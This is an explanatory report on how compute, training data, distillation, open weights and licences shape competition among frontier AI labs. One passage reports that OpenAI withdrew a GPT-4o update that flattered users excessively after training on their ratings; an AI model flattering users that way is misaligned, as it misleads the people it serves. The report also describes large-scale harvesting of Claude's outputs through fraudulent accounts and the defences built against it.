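| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, with some rented |
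| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's own figures for electrical capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into numbers of chips using the power consumption of each Nvidia generation and assumptions about the mix of generations. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years while its electrical capacity grew less than tenfold.

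The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta do not reveal how they divide chips between AI labs, cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or much less. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain than their overlapping ranges suggest, because an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's.

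The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Suppliers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a three-month delay, which leaves 16 million in operation and gives the five labs a share of about 38 per cent. With a six-month delay, only 12 million would be running and the share would be about half. Frontier labs probably do use under half of the world's AI compute, as is usually stated, but this depends on how quickly data centres install chips.

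Recommendation systems at Google and Meta use much of the rest. Some also goes to smaller language-model developers, people running open-weight models, and models for images, biology and robotics. A hyperscaler's ownership share therefore overstates how much compute it devotes to advanced language models, but not its power to decide who gets the chips next year.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and their share may rise quickly. If the two firms quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, a 20 per cent share would double in about two and a half years and exceed 80 per cent in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Long before then, the two firms would run short of chips to rent from others, and their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

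### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

A lab that rents computing power needs a supplier willing to build capacity for it years ahead, and suppliers have wanted a stake in the lab in return. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. The lab can use part of such an investment to pay the investor for computing, and the investor also gains if the lab's value rises. The lab gets money and chips that it could not easily get elsewhere.

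Relying on a few cloud suppliers also creates conflicts of interest. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that its three main cloud suppliers compete with it, need chips for their own products and might serve themselves first. They could also learn about Anthropic's plans from how it uses their machines. All three are Anthropic's customers as well.

Korinek and Vipra were especially worried about exclusive contracts. When they wrote in 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and was also developing its own models, so it could have cut off a competitor's computing power. They acknowledged that close ties between supplier and developer can also lower prices by removing one of two profit margins, and can protect investments that are useful only to one partner.

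That exclusivity has since ended, and OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in early 2026. Anthropic spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using scheduling software that it says took years to develop. It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from SpaceX, whose AI division, xAI, is a rival lab. Part of this capacity is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built for its own models and then rented out in full. InterCapital, an investment firm, notes that either side can leave one of the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice. Having several suppliers makes a lab less dependent on any one of them, but nearly all the major suppliers have AI products of their own.

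Anthropic also plans a data-centre programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide the sites and power, and Anthropic will lease the computers, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. Potential financing for the company's infrastructure includes $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Anthropic would gain more control over how it uses the machines but would still rely on Google and Amazon, which are also its competitors, for some of the money.

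### The natural-monopoly argument

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the standard example, because a second network under the same street would double the cost without delivering more water.

Korinek and Vipra argue that the market for frontier models is becoming more concentrated. Each generation costs much more to develop than the last, so a market of a given size can support fewer developers. If customers pay M dollars a year above the cost of running the models, and each firm must spend F dollars a year to stay at the frontier, then roughly M/F firms at most can survive for long. When F grows faster than M, firms must leave. Price competition speeds this up, because firms that cut prices to the cost of running their models have nothing left to cover F. Similarly, in early internet markets, many firms entered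 and lost heavily, and the one or two that survived could then raise their prices.

The leading lab could have other advantages. Customers dislike changing suppliers, and their use of a model produces data for improving it. A lab with a better model can also use it to do research and write code for the next one, which might steadily widen its lead. This last idea was fairly speculative in 2024. By October 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading, it was Anthropic's central business plan, and the company told investors that it expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed.

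But Korinek and Vipra also give reasons for doubt. M may grow as fast as F. Unlike members of a social network, ChatGPT users gain little directly when others join. The leader's advantage had also shrunk in their data. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft. By September 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place in a public ranking 17 months after its founding.

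Two years later, the market still has no single winner. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the lead, with Google close behind. OpenAI once seemed out of reach, but Anthropic has overtaken it on some measures. M has grown, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times its revenue a year earlier.

There are now fewer independent developers, however. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier was an important reason. xAI, their best example of a successful new entrant, had an unusually rich founder. It is now a division of SpaceX and rents computing power to its competitors.

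Several labs now pay separately for similar training runs. A single firm might do this more cheaply, but revenue and investors' money have so far been enough to pay for the duplication, so continuing rivalry does not disprove the claim about costs. The evidence fits a small group of very large firms better than it fits a monopoly. Customers can choose among these firms, but that does not help a new developer who needs a million chips, and competition among labs has not made the chip market less concentrated.

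### What a bust might do

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, published by the Brookings Institution, expects a collapse in AI spending to strengthen the large firms' hold, even if it makes chips cheap. A bust like those of the railways could let the dominant companies absorb their weakened rivals, unless regulators act first.

Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, uses earlier infrastructure booms to explain how a few firms could end up with most of the computing power for AI. American railways consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the track. But the track lasted for decades, and farmers who used it to reach larger markets kept much of the benefit, partly because regulators eventually limited freight rates. Fibre-optic cable from the 1990s also outlasted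 the companies that laid it and served the businesses of the next two decades. Kshirsagar estimates that an AI chip has a useful life of one to three years, so newcomers who bought a bankrupt firm's chips would be competing against companies with much better ones. Only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have enough income from other businesses to keep replacing theirs.

The short lifetime of chips is the weakest part of this argument. Rental prices for GPUs rose in 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which xAI had opened in 2024, and part of a newer site, so two-year-old chips evidently still had value. But those prices come from a shortage, and in a bust the customers who now pay for older chips would be the first to stop.

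The labs' contracts are a stronger reason to expect consolidation. If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, it would still owe large fixed payments to the companies that own its computers, and those companies could take a bigger stake in it or give the chips to their own labs. They would be hurt too, because Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, and they are spending on the expectation that it and others will pay. But a company with a profitable advertising or software business could survive a loss that would put a lab out of business, or a cloud firm that does little except rent out AI chips.

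Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models might remain useful after investors have lost their money, as the old railway track did. Weights do not wear out, and anyone with a copy could keep running them. Chips too slow for training the next frontier model might still be good enough to run existing ones, and they would be cheap in a bust.

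## Who holds the data that models learn from

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 mainly on text that anyone could have collected, and public web pages still supply most of the text for pretraining. In later stages of training, developers rely more on data that they buy, record from their own users or generate with other models, and outsiders can get much less of this data.

### Public web text

Model developers usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that a non-profit has built since 2008. Filtered versions of it made up over 80 per cent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

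Site owners can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. But *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger system, cites a finding by the network company Cloudflare that the AI search firm Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had barred it.

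Few sites barred AI crawlers before August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its own crawler would obey sites' robots.txt files. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how sites' restrictions changed afterwards. Their group, the Data Provenance Initiative, audited 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public training collections (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). One sample combined the 2,000 largest domains in each collection, 3,950 in all, and another took 10,000 at random from those common to all three. The researchers recovered monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from the Internet Archive, covering January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if the site completely barred at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive.

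In about a year, the restricted share of all the text rose from around 1 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent, and on the largest domains from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4, and they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file. The restricted shares overstate what most developers lost, because text counted as restricted if even one crawler was barred. On C4's largest domains, sites barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 per cent of the text, Anthropic's and Common Crawl's from 13.3 per cent each, and Meta's from 4.1 per cent.

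Later studies count sites, so their figures are not directly comparable with these shares of text. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6 per cent of the million most visited sites and a quarter of the top thousand blocked OpenAI's training crawler. News organisations block the most. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that roughly three quarters of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than a tenth of the top retailers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their block lists and blocked more of them than misinformation sites did.

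This has changed the mix of text more than its overall quality. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, the share of text from outlets rated highly for factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. But the share that an automatic grader classified as educational rose slightly, from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since.

Universities and small companies depend on Common Crawl, and 9.5 per cent of the top million sites now block it, though many of those sites probably object mainly to commercial AI. Blocking does not remove pages Common Crawl has already collected. More than a fifth of the text that FineWeb's educational edition took from the web before 2024 came from pages that were closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Anyone can still download that text. Newcomers have more trouble getting recent text, especially news.

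### Licensed archives and paid crawling

Some publishers block crawlers so that they can sell access. Press reports in 2024 valued Reddit's licence to Google at about $60 million a year and News Corp's agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers but barred others, and they attribute the difference to licensing agreements.

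A small developer is unlikely to get a deal like these. Paid crawling could help, because a site sets a price per page and any crawler can pay it. Cloudflare began testing such a system in July 2025, and *terms.txt* proposes a file in which sites would state their conditions and charges. But even low prices would be a burden for small developers. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per page, ten billion pages would cost $10 million. That is more than half the computing cost of the Olmo 3 family, but 0.02 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

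Companies that run search engines have another advantage, because a site that blocks training may also disappear from search results if the same bot serves both purposes. According to *terms.txt*, more than a third of classifiable crawler requests came from bots with several purposes. Google, however, lets sites refuse training for its Gemini models and stay in its search results. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample, 8.9 per cent of sites refused this training, while 4 per cent blocked Google's search crawler.

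### Copyright

Whether developers need a licence depends on copyright law. In the United States the main question is whether training counts as fair use, which requires no permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on training with books within days of each other. William Alsup held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books, including printed ones that it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had shown too little evidence of harm. But he thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, since large numbers of machine-written books could ruin the market for human ones. A few months earlier, a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had copied a legal publisher's summaries to build a competing search tool. These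 trial court rulings do not bind other courts.

Anthropic settled the claim over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement equals about 1 per cent of the $141 billion the company had raised by October 2026, but nearly 90 times the computing cost of the Olmo 3 family. A rich company can take a legal risk of this size because it can pay if it loses, but a small company has to avoid the risk because losing would force it to close.

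Paying authors does not necessarily favour large firms, however. The settlement was for piracy, and under Alsup's ruling a developer can avoid that cost by buying the books. A million second-hand books at $10 each would cost $10 million before scanning, a large sum for a non-profit but a small part of a frontier developer's budget. The form of payment matters more. Large fixed fees are a barrier to small developers, but a royalty based on revenue would pay creators and cost a newcomer little until it had customers.

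### User conversations and the feedback loop

*Compute Focus*, an essay on competition in AI, notes that web crawls help mainly with pretraining and much less with fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. The largest technology companies can collect data for those last two stages from their own users, including what people type into chatbots, which a web crawler cannot collect.

A model's developer records what people ask, which shows what tasks they need done. It also records how they react, such as by rating an answer, asking again or deleting code that the model wrote. Staff and software then pick out the failures, remove private details and turn some conversations into training examples. A better model attracts more users, who supply more data. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes this loop as one advantage of companies that own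 both models and widely used products, but does not measure it.

The returns diminish quickly when a developer asks a general question, such as which of two styles of answer people prefer. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If people are evenly divided between two styles, 10,000 votes estimate the share who prefer the first with a standard error of half a percentage point, and a million votes reduce that error to a twentieth of a point. A firm with a million votes has a hundred times the data of a firm with 10,000, but the extra precision will rarely change its decision.

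Size is a more lasting advantage for rare questions. Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling in the Google search antitrust case cited a comparison of 3.7 million distinct search phrases, of which 93 per cent were entered only on Google and under 5 per cent only on Microsoft's Bing. Bing could not learn from clicks on searches that its users never made. Language models can generalise from similar questions, so they probably depend less on seeing each one, but they may have the same problem with unusual software errors or specialised office tasks.

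The feedback loop between users and model quality seems to have been weak so far in chatbots. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on some measures despite OpenAI's early lead in customers, though Anthropic's success with programmers may have given it more useful data per user. Training on user feedback can also make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and later said that training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Business contracts also limit the loop, since OpenAI does not by default train on what companies send through its API.

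### Expert tasks and practice environments

For reinforcement learning, a developer needs problems the model can attempt many times and a reliable way to grade each attempt. A practice environment for programming might contain a copy of a real project with a known bug, tools for editing and running it, and tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. For law or medicine, a specialist may write the task and a list of points a good answer must contain.

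Such material is mostly private. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor hire specialists to write it, and model developers also make their own. Outsiders can buy from these companies, but a competitor may acquire the supplier. After Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in 2025, Google and OpenAI cut back their work with it. Some environments are free, and anyone can use public code to build more. But a task loses much of its value once a model can solve it every time, so developers have to keep paying for harder ones.

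### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also have one model write training data for another. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls such synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day. A company with a strong model and plenty of chips can make as much as it wants. Others have to use an open-weight model or pay for a closed one, and training on that model's answers is called distillation.

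In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from all the probabilities that the stronger teacher model assigns to the possible next tokens. The software adjusts the student to lower

−Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₛ(v)

where pₜ(v) and pₛ(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. If the teacher gives one word 90 per cent and another 8 per cent, the student learns that the second was also plausible. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) explains distillation this way, but Lambert points out that it does not work through an API, which does not reveal the necessary probabilities. A competitor can do something simpler:

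1. It writes or collects prompts that require the skill it wants.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers.
3. It discards answers that fail a test or get a low grade.
4. It fine-tunes its own model on the rest, using the same loss as in pretraining.

The student thus acquires some of what the teacher's developer paid experts, users and chip owners to help produce. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts distillation as a cheap and efficient way to transfer skills when the teacher's owner permits it. The terms of the leading APIs have long forbidden customers to use distillation to build competing models.

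Lambert argues that distillation can help a trailing developer quickly improve a skill for which it has no training process of its own. But a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, and in reinforcement learning the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes up most of the compute. A stronger model can still help at that stage by writing tasks and grading attempts. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have used Claude for both.

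### The dispute over Kimi K3

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert estimated Moonshot's and MiniMax's shares came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets. He thought this much text could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make almost no difference.

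Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had developed it by distilling Anthropic's Fable. He also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (Stan, *White House*, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that Moonshot had not commented and that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The administration was defending open-weight models in general at the same time, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

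Some American researchers were also doubtful. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute pointed out that Fable had been public only since July 1, which left about two weeks to collect its answers, train a model and release it. This is a strong argument against K3 having got most of its ability from Fable, but it does not rule out a late round of fine-tuning, which can be short. The last round of fine-tuning for Olmo 3's chat version would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, although K3 is a far larger model.

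In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

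If these figures are right, DeepSeek's use was no longer negligible. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own and kept some of the exchanges for training. It suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its model partly to collect real users' requests, which it then ran through Claude. This would give a follower both users' questions and a leader's answers.

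The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and they include exchanges that may never have been used for training. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, and the details it gives make large-scale harvesting by Moonshot plausible. But it says most of the requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus, an older line of models, and it does not say how much K3 gained or link K3 to Fable. The evidence for Kratsios's specific claim is therefore weaker than the evidence that Moonshot used Claude's output.

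The law may not help Anthropic much. According to LawAI, a legal research group, trade secret law protects only information that its owner tries to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The case would be stronger if a competitor had obtained a model's complete hidden reasoning, as Anthropic now alleges. SiliconANGLE reported that many people noticed Anthropic had trained its own models on copyrighted text from the internet.

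Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called distillation ultimately a technical question. OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who try to extract a model's reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, asks some customers to prove their identity and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had reduced the amount of data harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company said the number of reasoning tokens harvested had fallen to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level. Anthropic called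 the evidence early, and it cannot count harvesting it fails to detect.

Such defences also affect honest customers. A researcher who wants to study how Claude reaches an answer now sees a summary too. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. If the defences keep working, leading developers will have more exclusive use of the data their models produce, and the developers behind them will need more chips, experts and users of their own.

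### Open collections

Several groups have assembled training text that anyone may lawfully copy and share. The Common Pile, which the non-profit EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, has eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books and government documents. At four bytes per token this is about two trillion tokens, a third of the mix that Ai2 prepared for Olmo 3. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, is about the same size and covers many languages. Both draw on sources such as Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books, so combining them would give a developer less than twice as much text.

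The Common Pile describes two small models, called Comma, trained on openly licensed text. Each has seven billion weights. One was trained on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, with some of the text repeated. They performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were released in 2023. They were strong on factual knowledge and programming but weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because few personal blogs and hobby sites have open licences.

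Both Comma models performed well below Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, but that is weak evidence about the quality of open text, because Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens. This required about 20 times as much compute as the larger Comma run, estimated at six FLOP per weight per token. Pleias has trained only small models on Common Corpus, with up to three billion weights. Nobody has shown whether open text alone is enough to train a frontier model, which would probably need more of it than these collections contain.

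The collections are mostly documents, so a developer still needs conversations, graded answers and practice tasks for the later stages of training. Ai2 has published its own data for those stages for others to reuse, but it needed donated cloud credits as well as its time on Frontier to produce the synthetic part. Lambert mentions this to show that Chinese companies are not the only ones that learn from models they do not own.

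## What a user can do with a downloaded model

Few people can collect trillions of tokens or pay specialists to write practice tasks, but anyone with enough disk space can download weights that a company produced that way. The four freedoms of free software, which the Open Source Initiative largely carried over to AI, are one way to judge what users gain from the download. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) caution, however, that AI systems raise problems that ordinary software does not. Users have considerable freedom to use and share downloaded weights, less freedom to change them, and little freedom to study them.

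### Using, sharing and changing

A downloaded model works without an account, and its developer cannot withdraw it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after they complained. People who run their own copy do not face that risk, and they can use it without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, because the model is small enough to fit on the phone.

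A user can copy a downloaded model as easily as software. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models. They would take about three and a half hours to download over a connection of one gigabit per second.

Users can change a model by fine-tuning it, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a version of Kimi K3 that outsiders shrank to fit on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

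### Why weights are unlike source code

If a payroll program miscalculates overtime, a programmer with the source code can search for the word "overtime", read the rule, correct it and check that no other rule has changed. If a neural network makes the same mistake, a user can open the file of weights but will find only billions of unlabelled numbers. Each weight takes part in many computations, and any one fact or behaviour depends on many weights. Researchers can trace some behaviour by recording the activity inside the network, but this is slow and explains only part of what the network does.

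The owner therefore corrects the network by training it on examples of overtime calculated properly. This may fix the mistake, but it may also make the network worse at something else, because the same weights are also used for other tasks. The owner can find out only by testing the whole network again.

Fine-tuning also makes changes hard to pass around. A programmer can send a patch of ten lines to fix a program of a million lines. Ordinary fine-tuning alters nearly every weight a little, so the "patch" is as large as the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, reduces the problem. A network stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and trains two thin ones, B and A, whose product is added to it:

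W′ = W + BA

If the matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, those two matrices together contain 131,072 weights, under 1 per cent as many. Someone who already has the model can download this small addition and apply it.

### Raffel's proposal

Linux grew because Torvalds could merge patches from strangers. Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, asked in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023) why nobody develops neural networks that way. A developer typically trains a model, releases it and later replaces it with another trained from scratch, so improvements that outsiders made to the first are lost. Raffel proposed that communities should instead keep improving a shared model, which would require several things that programmers take for granted:

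- small patches, so that contributors need not send a whole model;
- a way to merge changes that people made independently;
- tests to decide which contributions to accept;
- version numbers that tell users whether an update will break what they have built on the model.

Raffel's group then built *Git-Theta* (2023), an extension of Git, the program that most software projects use to track changes. Git normally treats a file of weights as a single block, so it can report only that the file has changed. Git-Theta tracks the groups of weights inside the file, stores small updates such as LoRA's efficiently, and can merge two versions by averaging their weights.

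Merging is the hardest of Raffel's requirements. Two patches to different parts of a program usually work together, and Git warns the programmer if they change the same lines. But two contributors who fine-tune the same network nearly always change the same weights. If one contributor's training raises a weight by 0.03 and the other's lowers it by 0.03, averaging the two versions cancels both changes. Changes that do not cancel can still interfere with each other, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights.

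### What merging has achieved

Merging models can work well if they all started from the same pretrained weights. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of an image-recognition model with different settings, then averaged their weights. The averaged model was more accurate than the best single copy and took no more computation to run.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues extended the idea to different tasks. They subtracted the original weights w₀ from the weights wᵢ of a model fine-tuned for task i, which gave a list of changes τᵢ for that task, and then added several such lists to the original:

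w = w₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

A user who has downloaded a model's weights can edit them directly. "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" describes fine-tuning a model on a task, listing how much each weight changed, and adding that list to the original weights. The list is first multiplied by a number, λ, which controls how strongly the changes apply. Subtracting the list instead can reduce a behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting changes from the original model, the share of its outputs that were toxic fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent.

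TIES-Merging, a later method that Raffel also worked on, handles conflicts between contributors' changes. It discards the smallest changes, determines whether the remaining ones raise or lower each weight overall, and averages only the changes in that direction. The merged models did better than simple averages but worse than a model trained on all the tasks together.

Developers now use merging too. Ai2 averaged the weights from several training runs to make Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. For its 2025 model Command A, the Canadian company Cohere trained separate specialist models in subjects such as code and mathematics, merged them and trained the result further. In each case, the work was done within one organization, from the same starting weights and to a single plan. Hobbyists also merge models made by strangers, which an ordinary PC can do, but no leading model appears to have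 been built by incorporating outsiders' changes over successive releases.

Contributors to one family of models cannot easily help improve another. Two networks trained from different random starting points may learn the same skill but arrange it differently, so averaging their weights produces nonsense. The weights of Kimi K3 and Meta's models also differ in number and shape, so they cannot be averaged at all. Distillation can transfer a skill from one to the other, but it requires new training.

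### Licences

Users of free software can rely on a few standard licences that lawyers understand, and some open-weight developers use the same ones. DeepSeek chose MIT, and Meta put its Muse Glimmer model under the similar Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Other developers write their own licences, and Willison collects those that do not meet the open-source definition.

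| Model or licence | Main condition |
|---|---|
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | Keep the legal notices |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Companies that host models for others need a separate agreement once group revenue passes $20 million in 12 months |
| Devstral 2 (2025), from Mistral | No rights at all for companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue, or for their employees |
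| Mistral's non-production licence | No commercial use without a separate licence, whatever the company's size |

The last of these comes from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model larger than Glimmer, under more restrictive terms that let "many developers" use it for free.

Moonshot tightened its terms between K2 and K3. Under the K2 terms, a company that earned more than $20 million a month from products or services using the model only had to display a name on the screen. The K3 threshold is $20 million a year and counts all revenue of the company and its affiliates. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls this comically low because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, Reuters reported that Moonshot wants up to 30 per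 cent of the revenue in some of its agreements with companies above the threshold.

Moonshot has a commercial reason for this, since a permissive licence lets a cloud company sell access to a model without having paid to train it. BestHub, a Chinese technology site, attributes the stricter licences to price cuts by Alibaba, Baidu and other cloud companies, which offered cheap coding subscriptions using open models and undercut the model developers' own services.

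People who use an open-weight model through a host may also have fewer rights than those who download it. Databricks, a data company, offers models from Moonshot, one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. Databricks forbids customers to use the models' outputs to build or distil a competing system.

None of these licences works like copyleft, so a company can fine-tune a DeepSeek model and keep the result closed. A copyleft licence for weights would have an uncertain legal basis, because copyleft relies on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects numbers that training produces.

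### Openness and market power

Even a model with a perfect licence might not weaken the large firms. Widder, Whittaker and West found in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that companies use "open" in confusing ways, often as marketing. They developed the argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). Besides a model, an AI system needs data, labour, software tools and computing power, and opening the model does not change who controls them. A start-up that builds on free weights still has to rent chips, often from one of the firms it hoped to compete with.

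The large firms can also benefit from openness. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two free toolkits for building neural networks. When outsiders learn these tools, the two companies can more easily hire them and fit their work into company products. Widder and colleagues add that companies invoke openness when they lobby, presenting their models as good for innovation and democracy. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness by itself does not disperse power.

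Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, appeared to stop as it tried to catch OpenAI and Anthropic, and then returned to the practice in 2026. Constellation Research attributes the return to rising inference costs and to companies' wish for more control over the models they use. A user of open weights therefore depends on a large company continuing to find it worthwhile to release them. Meta also kept its most capable model, Muse Wonder, closed, and three days later released Muse Spark Open, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer through their clouds.

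But market power includes the power to charge high prices, and here downloadable models do make a difference. Let p be the price of using an open-weight model and v the most a customer would pay for whatever extra quality and convenience a closed model offers. The closed lab can keep that customer only if its price P satisfies

P ≤ p + v

Any company with the chips can host a permissively licensed model, so competition among hosts pushes p towards the cost of running it. The closed lab then has to lower its price or increase v, even if the customer never switches, as long as the customer could. The industry analyst Patience (2026) argues in the newsletter *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share.

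Some customers do switch. In August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and eight of the ten models that handled the most text there had open weights. OpenRouter's customers presumably compare prices more than most, so their choices are weak evidence about the whole market. According to Mozilla's September report, the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the leading closed model and scored slightly lower.

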